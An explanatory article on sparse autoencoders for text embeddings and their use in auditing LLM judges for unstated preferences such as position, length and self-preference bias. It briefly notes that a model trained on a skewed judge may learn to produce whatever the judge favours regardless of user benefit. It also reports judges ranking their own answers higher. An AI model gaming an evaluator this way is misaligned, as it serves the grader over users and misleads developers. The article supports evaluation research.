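# Sparse autoencoders on text embeddings, and their use in finding the hidden preferences of LLM judges

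## Text embeddings, LLM judges and unlisted biases

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to pick the better of two answers or to score one answer. LLM judges now do much of the grading that people once did, and their choices follow patterns that their instructions don't mention. One way to look for these patterns uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model assigns to whole texts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such a list as a few active features, can break the difference between two answers into parts, many of which a person can name. A statistical model then tests which parts correlate with the judge's choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied this method to three commercial judges on 27,734 pairs of answers in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*.

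### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the length of the text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model that Wedgwood and colleagues used, returns 1,536 numbers whether the text is one sentence or several pages. The sample output in *Vector embeddings*, an OpenAI guide for developers, contains values such as −0.0069 and −0.0240.

Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 1,536 dimensions. OpenAI scales every arrow to length 1, so two embeddings can differ only in direction. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike they are. For two arrows u and v of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₁₅₃₆v₁₅₃₆. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

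Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings because developers train for this. A typical training set holds pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training makes the embeddings of paired texts more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar. The match between similarity and meaning is still loose. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, points out that high similarity may come from shared meaning, a looser relatedness, or little more than shared words.

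A single coordinate of a modern text embedding usually means nothing that a person could read. In a bag of words, an older representation that *LDIR* (2025) contrasts with modern embeddings, each coordinate counts one word. Training adjusts the angles between modern embeddings. Rotating all the vectors together changes every coordinate but keeps every angle the same, so this training does not line up coordinate 412 with politeness or any other concept. OpenAI also trains its models so that users can cut numbers off the end of the list, which gives the early coordinates more weight but still does not attach a concept to any one of them.

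Experiments that remove dimensions are consistent with this. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), on compressing embeddings, cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions only slightly harms retrieval and classification. Models differ in how many dimensions they can lose. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), E5-large lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to an eighth of their original size, while two other models hardly declined at 8 dimensions.

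Readable meaning can still lie along directions that mix many coordinates. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) showed this for word embeddings, which assign a list of numbers to each word. Its method, independent component analysis, picks new axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The words "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" had high values on one new axis, and "cars" and "ferrari" had high values on another. The word "ferrari" also scored high on an axis for Italian things. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions of this kind in embeddings of whole texts.

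### Judges and reward models

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question, two answers and an instruction. The instruction may name criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, and may tell the judge to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.

The example from here on is an invented pair of answers to a user who starts a new job on Monday, feels nervous and asks how to prepare. The warm answer is: "Congratulations! Feeling nervous is completely natural, and it shows how much you care. Be yourself, stay open to learning, and remember that everyone was new once. Take things one day at a time. You are going to do wonderfully." The dry answer is: "Confirm the start time and entrance by Friday. Try the route at rush hour. Bring identification and bank details. Ask your manager which three tasks matter most this month. Write down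 each colleague's name and role after meeting them." Each has 39 words, so length in words cannot explain a choice between them. The choice could depend on warmth, on specificity, or on whether an answer addresses the feeling, as the warm one does, or the task, as the dry one does. Nobody can tell from one verdict which of these mattered.

Like an LLM judge, a reward model evaluates answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes a typical reward model as an LLM with its text output replaced by a single number. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. It usually scores each answer separately. Two answers are then compared by subtracting their scores, so the order of the answers doesn't affect the result.

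*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of judges' verdicts: ranking models, selecting preference data and supporting decisions in model development. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks of chat models, rely on LLM judges, so a skewed judge distorts their rankings. When a model is trained on a skewed judge's verdicts or rewards, the bias can spread to that model, which may learn to produce whatever the judge favours, whether or not it helps the user. For example, a model trained with a judge that favours reassurance may offer more reassurance and less planning.

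### Three known biases

The three best-known biases of LLM judges are towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers the judge wrote itself. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the first two in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve biases.

The length test starts with pairs of answers in which human annotators marked the better one. One model lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one, with instructions to keep the substance unchanged. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks each pair, and the test keeps only those in which it still rates the originally better answer higher. This left 291 of 500 pairs. For the position test, the researchers moved the better answer from first place to second. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

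| Judge | Length (%) | Position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5 | does not apply |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. The length figures are also probably a little low for judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the test excluded any pair in which the padding swayed that model.

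Position bias has since shrunk in some judges. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to five LLMs from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the verdicts hardly changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins differed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. One figure per judge is evidently not enough, because the bias can depend on the dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small gap of 0.041 on their set of chat answers, but on a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the same judge's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

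Verdicts that change after a swap are unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference label on 60–69% of the pairs with a stable verdict, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where the verdict changed, which is about chance.

Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after controlling for the question, the judge, the author and the order of presentation. But the judges scored completeness as one of five criteria, and longer clinical answers may well be more complete, so part of the gain may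 be a reward for content.

To measure self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They took the average rank that an answer received from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank it received from the model that wrote it. A positive difference means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The difference averaged 1.22 places, although the judges did not see which model had written each answer. The subtraction accounts for how highly the other judges ranked the answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers first, and the difference was 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but still placed it 0.32 higher than the others did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked its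 own judges for self-preference and found no strong pattern.

### What a list of biases leaves out

Each of these measurements required someone to suspect the bias first. To test for length bias, for example, somebody has to think of length, write a prompt that pads answers and build the pairs. JudgeBiasBench and CALM, the older catalogue that Lukassen and colleagues worked from, each cover twelve biases, but only CALM includes self-preference and only JudgeBiasBench includes concreteness. Neither has a test for whether an answer soothes the reader or gives them a list of tasks, which is the most obvious difference between the warm answer and the dry one.

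The tester must also guess the direction of the bias. The position test in JudgeBiasBench moves the better answer to second place, so it catches judges that prefer the first answer but would miss one that prefers the second, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the summaries. Padding poses the same problem because a judge may treat it as thorough or as long-winded, so Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others.

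Wedgwood and colleagues reversed the procedure. They took many answer pairs, with the judge's choice in each, and asked which differences between the answers, describable in words, were associated with the choices. This question is only about association, and its answer is a list of preferences, which are not necessarily biases.

In this sense, a judge has a preference when its choices are regularly linked to a describable difference between answers. The term does not imply that the judge wants anything. Some preferences are desirable, such as reliably choosing correct answers over incorrect ones.

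A bias is a preference for something that ought not to count. Zhou and colleagues divide what may affect a verdict into the qualities relevant to the task, the irrelevant attributes of the answers, and the surrounding context. They call a judge biased if changes in the irrelevant attributes or the context systematically shift its verdict while the relevant qualities stay fixed. They distinguish bias from plain error, since a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may just have failed at arithmetic. To apply this definition, someone must first decide which qualities are relevant, and no statistic can settle that. For example, warmth towards a nervous person may be padding or an important part of a good answer.

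A judge that disagrees with human annotators isn't necessarily wrong, and one that agrees with them may share their biases. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, the three judges agreed with the human choice in 68–70.5% of cases and with one another in about 82%. The gap could come from habits that the judges share, or from different people wanting different things. Two NLP researchers who labelled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues gave the same label to only 66.5% of them. Raw agreement also overstates how well a judge matches humans, since two raters will agree fairly often by chance. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common test set, corresponds to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

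### Measuring what goes with a choice

Finding preferences across thousands of pairs takes a way to weigh many differences at once. Logistic regression does this by turning a weighted sum of differences into a probability:

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one quality, positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does. The function σ maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. A computer picks the weights b that make the judge's actual choices most probable, often with a penalty on large weights.

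Suppose a model fitted to many pairs has a weight of 0.4 for warmth and 0.9 for specificity, with b₀ at zero. With the warm answer first, warmth is +1 and specificity is −1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the model gives the warm answer a 38% chance of being chosen, even though this imaginary judge favours warmth when all else is equal. Each weight describes how one difference relates to the choice when the other listed differences are held constant. It cannot correct for differences left out of the model, and when two differences nearly always occur together, it is hard to tell from the data which of them should get the weight.

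ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one measure of how well such a model predicts. It is the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher chance of being chosen in a random comparison where the judge chose the first answer than in a random comparison where the judge chose the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. ROC-AUC needs no cut-off, such as 50%, and depends only on the order of the predicted chances, so a model whose probabilities are all too high can still score well. Wedgwood and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of their pairs and computed ROC-AUC on the remaining 20%, so that a model could not score well by memorising the choices used for fitting.

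## How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding into features

A regression on a judge's choices needs a list of qualities to weigh, such as warmth and specificity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply candidates without anyone naming them first. It uses dictionary learning, which rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary shared by all the texts. The SAE is trained only on embeddings, so the judge's choices don't affect which directions it learns.

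### A sum of a few directions

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the sum as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Here x is the embedding, and x₀ is an offset that is the same for every text. Each d is a direction in the dictionary, a vector of length 1 with as many coordinates as the embedding. The number f in front of it is the activation, which is zero or positive. M is the number of features in the dictionary.

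"Sparse" means that nearly all the activations are zero for any one text. In an invented example, the warm answer's embedding might combine directions for reassurance (0.6), congratulations (0.4) and short instructions (0.3), with every other feature at zero. The dry answer might share only the direction for short instructions. People name the directions by interpreting them, and a direction may not have a sensible name.

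The dictionary usually has more directions than the embedding has coordinates. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, used 12,288 features for embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, though Wedgwood and colleagues used only 32 features for the differences between answers. When there are more directions than coordinates, the same embedding generally has infinitely many exact decompositions, most of which use many directions at once. The sparsity requirement narrows the choice by favoring decompositions that use few directions.

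### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE computes the activations with an encoder and rebuilds the embedding with a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc is a table of numbers with one row per feature. To score a feature, the encoder multiplies its row by the embedding x, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. The score is high when x points in the direction of that row. The list b_enc adds a constant to each score, and a negative constant makes a feature harder to activate. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the activations f. In the decoder, the columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, b_dec is the offset x₀, and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding.

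Training adjusts all these numbers, over many embeddings, to lower a loss. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the embedding x and its reconstruction x̂. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the activations become less sparse, and λ sets its weight. L_aux is an auxiliary term for features that have stopped being active, and its weight α is usually 1/32. Some methods of enforcing sparsity omit the penalty, and some omit the auxiliary term.

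A small reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are useful. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every input perfectly with one active feature, by having a separate direction for each input. Such a dictionary wouldn't show what different texts have in common.

### An example in the plane

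Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

The input lies on d₂, so x = (−0.5, 0.866), and the SAE may use one active feature. Suppose that the encoder's rows equal the dictionary directions and that b_enc and b_dec are zero. The scores are then:

- for d₁: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5
- for d₂: (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1
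- for d₃: (−0.5) × (−0.5) + (−0.866) × 0.866 = −0.5

The largest score is 1, so the activations are 0, 1 and 0. The decoder returns 1 × d₂, which is exactly x.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to shorten lists of numbers, instead finds the axis along which the data vary most, then the axis perpendicular to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Suppose that equal numbers of inputs lie on d₁, d₂ and d₃. A plane has only two perpendicular axes, so at least two of the three directions lie along neither axis. If one axis runs along d₁, an input on d₂ combines −0.5 of that axis with 0.866 of the other. These data also vary equally along every line through the centre, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary, and keeping only one axis loses half of the variation. The SAE rebuilds every input exactly from one active feature, but its dictionary needs three directions instead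 of two.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Early SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. They didn't penalize the number of active features directly because that number changes in whole steps, and training needs a penalty that changes smoothly. With the L1 penalty, the decoder's directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt embedding, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation.

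The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose an input contains an amount g of one direction and the SAE assigns it an activation a. The loss, (g − a)² + λa, is lowest at a = g − λ/2. With g = 1 and λ = 1, the activation is 0.5, so the SAE reconstructs the input at half its length. The loss is then 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, lower than the loss of 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If g is below λ/2, the activation is zero. In an audit, faint qualities of an answer would therefore register as absent.

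Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced shrinkage with a gated SAE. One part of its encoder determines which features are active, another estimates their amounts, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. The gated SAE typically needed half as many active features as an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the internal states of language models comparably well. Another design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero.

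### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the penalty and limits the number of active features directly. The encoder keeps the k largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, as the example in the plane did with k = 1. To check whether this removes shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the dictionary and the choice of active features fixed, and searched for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's activations for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

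One drawback is that TopK uses the same number of features for every text, whether it is a one-line refusal or a long answer on several subjects. It is also hard to change k after training. Gao and colleagues found that a trained TopK SAE's reconstruction improved a little when they allowed slightly more than k active features, then became much worse as they allowed more.

BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, keeping the B·k largest activations across all B inputs. Suppose a batch holds the warm answer, with activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the dry answer, with activations of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK would keep two activations from each answer. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the warm answer gets three active features and the dry answer gets one.

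During training, an answer's active features therefore depend on which other answers share its batch. That would be unacceptable in use, because the same answer could get different descriptions in different batches, so Bussmann and colleagues use a single fixed threshold after training. To set it, they take the smallest activation kept in each batch, which is 0.6 in the small batch above, and average it over many batches. Each input then keeps every activation above the threshold, however many there are.

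A BatchTopK SAE used a single feature for some internal states of GPT-2 Small and more than 80 for others. It reconstructed the states better than TopK at the same average number of active features, on both GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. But when the reconstructed states replaced the originals inside the model, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the smallest k. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features.

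The two rules also rest on different assumptions about the data. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows mathematically that TopK is equivalent to setting a separate penalty on extra active features for each input, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for all inputs. BatchTopK assumes that inputs are independent of one another and that, before the input is seen, every set of active features of a given size is equally likely. Real texts don't fit the second assumption well, since features such as congratulations and exclamation marks tend to occur together.

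### Features that stop being active

A feature that is never selected has no effect on the rebuilt embedding, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't improve it. Such a feature is called dead, and it may stay dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

The auxiliary term in the loss trains dead features to rebuild the part of the input that the active features missed, e = x − x̂. The dead features with the highest scores produce an estimate of it, ê, and the term is ‖e − ê‖², so training can lower the loss by turning dead features towards whatever the dictionary still misses. With this term, and with the encoder's rows initially equal to the decoder's directions, only 7% of the features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*,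 used the same kind of term for SAEs on embeddings of paper abstracts and ended with no dead features.

The auxiliary term works less well when very few features are allowed to be active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an increase in dead features on artificial data for BatchTopK SAEs that used the term and had an average of 15 active features. These features still activated occasionally, but too rarely for the test to count them as alive.

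### Choosing the number of active features

Letting more features be active at once improves the reconstruction but tends to make each feature harder to interpret. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured both effects on embeddings from SimLM, a model for searching text passages. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries, with 32 times as many features as each embedding has coordinates. They measured reconstruction error relative to the error from always predicting the average embedding. To test interpretability, they gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one random passage that did not activate it at all, and asked for the odd one out, which guessing would find 10% of the time.

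| Average active features (k) | Relative reconstruction error | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.164 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 76.4% |

The test probably makes the features look easier to interpret than they are, because it uses only the passages where each feature is most active. A feature with a clear meaning in those passages may have a muddled one at lower activations.

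The reconstruction error also depends on the embeddings. Shin and Kim kept 92.6% of the variance in sentence embeddings from E5, another embedding model, with 32 active features out of 12,288. A dictionary a third of that size kept nearly as much, 91.4%.

A poor choice of k can prevent an SAE from finding features that exist in the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Researchers can't check k this way on real embeddings, because nobody knows the true features or whether a true set exists.

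### Matryoshka training

The demand for sparsity can also distort the features, because one specific feature may do the work of two general ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three such distortions, all of which become more severe in larger dictionaries:

- Feature splitting replaces a general feature with specific ones. A dictionary may have features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation.
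- Feature absorption leaves a general feature with holes, where a more specific feature has taken over.
- Feature composition merges independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single feature for red triangles.

The researchers observed absorption in SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

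In an audit of a judge, absorption could hide part of a preference. Suppose a warmth feature is zero whenever an answer offers congratulations, as the warm answer to the nervous new employee does. A regression would then attribute part of the effect of warmth to congratulations.

Matryoshka training, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls, counteracts this by testing parts of the dictionary separately. The developer picks several sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, and the loss adds up the errors for all of them:

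L = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. With sizes of 100 and 1,000, for example, the first 100 features must reconstruct the input as well as they can without the other 900. If a general feature fails to activate on an input it should cover, the loss now rises, because the specific feature that would compensate is outside the first 100. Early features therefore tend to be general and later ones specific.

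Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which specific features always occurred with a general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general feature was inactive whenever one of its specific features was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered both the general and the specific features. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka training reduced absorption and produced more distinct directions, but slightly increased reconstruction error.

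*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that features at the same level of a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or hard to interpret, and that a second training run may not produce the same ones. In the *SynthSAEBench* tests, Matryoshka SAEs also had more dead features than plain BatchTopK SAEs when few features could be active.

### PCA, clustering and topic models

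Several older methods also summarise a collection of texts using a limited number of parts. They differ from an SAE mainly in their assumptions about how those parts combine.

| Method | Starting point | Description of one text | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Embeddings | An amount on every axis, positive or negative | The axes are perpendicular, with no more of them than coordinates |
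| k-means clustering | Embeddings | Membership of one cluster | Each text belongs to exactly one group |
| Topic model | Word counts | Shares of several topics, adding up to 1 | Each topic is a set of probabilities for words |
| SAE | Embeddings | Positive amounts of a few features | Few features are active at once, and their directions add up |

K-means puts each text in the cluster with the nearest centre. In the example with three directions in the plane, k-means with three clusters would do as well as the SAE, because every input lies exactly on one of three points. K-means is less efficient when qualities overlap, as they do in answers to the same question, where one answer can be warm, specific and long at the same time. If ten qualities can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. K-means would need a cluster for each, while an SAE could in principle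 describe them all with ten features.

Shin and Kim say that clustering often finds only broad topics such as politics, while their SAE had a feature for the critical reception of films and albums. This contrast is weaker, because k-means can also make finer distinctions if it has more clusters.

A standard topic model, such as latent Dirichlet allocation, ignores word order, so it is good at finding what a text is about but poor at finding qualities that depend on phrasing, such as whether advice sounds tentative. Its topic shares for each text must also add up to 1, so more of one topic means less of the others, whereas an SAE's activations have no fixed total.

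### The superposition hypothesis

The usual argument for large dictionaries is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a neural network represents many more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere, but the interference stays small when few concepts are present at once.

The plane holds three feature directions where only two perpendicular ones would fit, and the SAE still reconstructs inputs with one active feature correctly. When the input contains both d₁ and d₂, so that x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), the encoder from the example gives each a score of 0.5 instead of 1, because the two directions partly cancel. The decoder then rebuilds x at half its length. No choice of weights for this kind of encoder gets all the single directions and all the pairs right. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention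 the same problem in trained SAEs, where an encoder that computes every activation in one step can do worse than a separate search for the best activations of each input.

Interference is milder in a space of 1,536 dimensions, which has room for far more than 1,536 nearly perpendicular directions. Shin and Kim found that the directions in their dictionary had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04. Random directions in such a space are also nearly perpendicular, so this result is consistent with superposition but only weak evidence for it.

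Superposition remains a hypothesis, both for language models and for text embeddings. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list methods that look for planes or curved surfaces instead. But an SAE can be useful even if the hypothesis is false. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that an accurate, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if it missed part of what the network computes. An audit requires even less of the SAE, because it uses the features to describe answers and makes no claim about how the embedding model works.

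### From sparse coding to text embeddings

The method is older than language models. Gao and colleagues trace it to 1993, when Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than coordinates. In 1996, Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data. Sparse autoencoders followed in the 2000s, and Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013.

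Researchers applied these ideas to word embeddings before they turned to the internal states of language models. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn word embeddings into longer lists of numbers, most of them zero. In 2018, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words, and Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE, a method that produces sparse word embeddings with an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Trifonov and colleagues on sparse, interpretable sentence embeddings.

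Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to language models in 2021. Interest grew after Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable features in a model's internal states. Those states change with every word or part of a word, so an SAE trained on them describes a text piece by piece, whereas an SAE trained on text embeddings describes the whole text at once. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings in 2024, using the same embedding model that Wedgwood and colleagues used.

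## What the features of a text embedding stand for

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate sets of TopK SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. GPT-4o then wrote a short label for each feature, based on the five abstracts that activated it most and a random sample that did not activate it.

Many labels name subjects, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background" or "Sparsity in Neural Networks". Others describe what a text does. A feature labelled "Critique or refutation of theories" was most active on abstracts about string theory, star clusters and dark matter, which have little in common except that each questions a claim or rules something out. Another feature was active on humorous writing. Auditing an LLM judge requires this second kind of feature, because two answers to the same question usually share a subject but differ in how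 they address it.

O'Neill and colleagues describe their work as the first application of SAEs to text embeddings from large language models in their introduction, but as "one of the first" in their abstract. The second claim is safer, because they cite work by Linus Lee from the same year, which used SAEs on embeddings to alter generated text, and 2018 work by Trifonov and colleagues.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

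A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but slowly. These are the errors on the astronomy abstracts, relative to the error from always predicting the average:

| Active features (k) | 3,072 features | 6,144 features | 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
| 32 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| 128 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.094 |

For a fixed k, the error is roughly c·n^(−α), where n is the number of features, c is a constant and α is between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the number of features therefore reduces the error by only 8–12%, while raising k from 16 to 128 halves it.

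Dictionary size more clearly affects how specific the features are. O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features. They matched each feature in a larger SAE to the feature in a smaller one whose direction was most similar. All three astronomy SAEs had a general feature for periodicity. The larger ones added narrower features near it, and only the largest had one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth. This is a mild case of feature splitting, because the general feature remained alongside the specific ones.

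Other concepts did not split. Each of the three SAEs had exactly one feature for O-type stars, the hottest class of ordinary stars. When k was 16 for every dictionary size, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in the smallest dictionary had near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95) in both larger ones. Far fewer did at higher k. So k also affects how fine-grained the features are, and the three main SAEs differed in k (16, 32 and 64) as well as in size.

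These settings partly determine which preferences an audit can find. A dictionary of a few dozen features might have one for warmth, while a dictionary of thousands might have separate ones for congratulations, reassurance and encouragement. The larger dictionary could show which kind of warmth correlates with the judge's choices, but each narrow feature would be active in fewer answers, leaving less data for estimating its weight.

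A single SAE can also contain groups of related features, which O'Neill and colleagues call feature families. Each family has a frequent, general "parent" and rarer, more specific "children". In the astronomy SAE with 9,216 features, one family covers machine learning and includes features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. To find families, the researchers counted how often each pair of features was active on the same abstract, kept the strongest links, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.

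The typical family had five to seven features. In the smallest astronomy SAE, child features occurred with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another, as expected if the parent is a general concept and the children are separate subtypes. In the smallest machine-learning SAE, the ratio was only 2.4. In each SAE, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe well, so most features had no clear place in a hierarchy.

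### Shared words and shared meanings

Some features seem to depend on the spelling of words as much as their meaning. O'Neill and colleagues built a search tool that displays the most active features for a query. For "measurable signatures of stochasticity in star formation in galaxies", these include two relevant features, "Star formation and related processes" and "Stochastic processes in astrophysics". They also include "Measure problem in cosmology", "Signature change in cosmology" and "Starobinsky inflation model", which have nothing to do with star formation. These probably appear because the query contains "measurable", "signatures" and "star".

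Shin and Kim found similar cases in their SAE, which they trained on 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. One feature was active on sentences about Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. Another was active on sentences about translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary. Other features picked out rhyme schemes, the number 21 and sentences containing "there is". The median feature was active on only about one sentence in 100,000.

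A feature's label also depends on the texts used to write it. O'Neill and colleagues compared the directions in their astronomy SAEs with those in their machine-learning SAEs and found ten pairs that were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but had different labels. One direction was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astronomy and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. It may stand for parts of any larger structure, or for little more than words beginning with "sub". In both cases, the label was accurate for its own collection but would be misleading if applied to the other. Likewise, a label from an audit describes how a feature appeared in one set of answers and may not fit answers on other topics.

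### Features in search

Most of the work on SAEs for text embeddings concerns search, where a program embeds a query and returns the texts with the most similar embeddings. A user can edit the query by changing a feature's activation. Raising the activation by δ and decoding the result adds δd to the rebuilt embedding, where d is the feature's direction.

O'Neill and colleagues tested this on 50 real queries from each of their two fields. They set one of the query's active features to zero, raised an unrelated feature, and retrieved the ten closest abstracts. A language model compared the new results with the originals and chose, from five options, which features had changed. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the SAE edits were about 20% more accurate than the rewritten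 queries. The test used only features with very reliable labels, so it shows what the best features can do.

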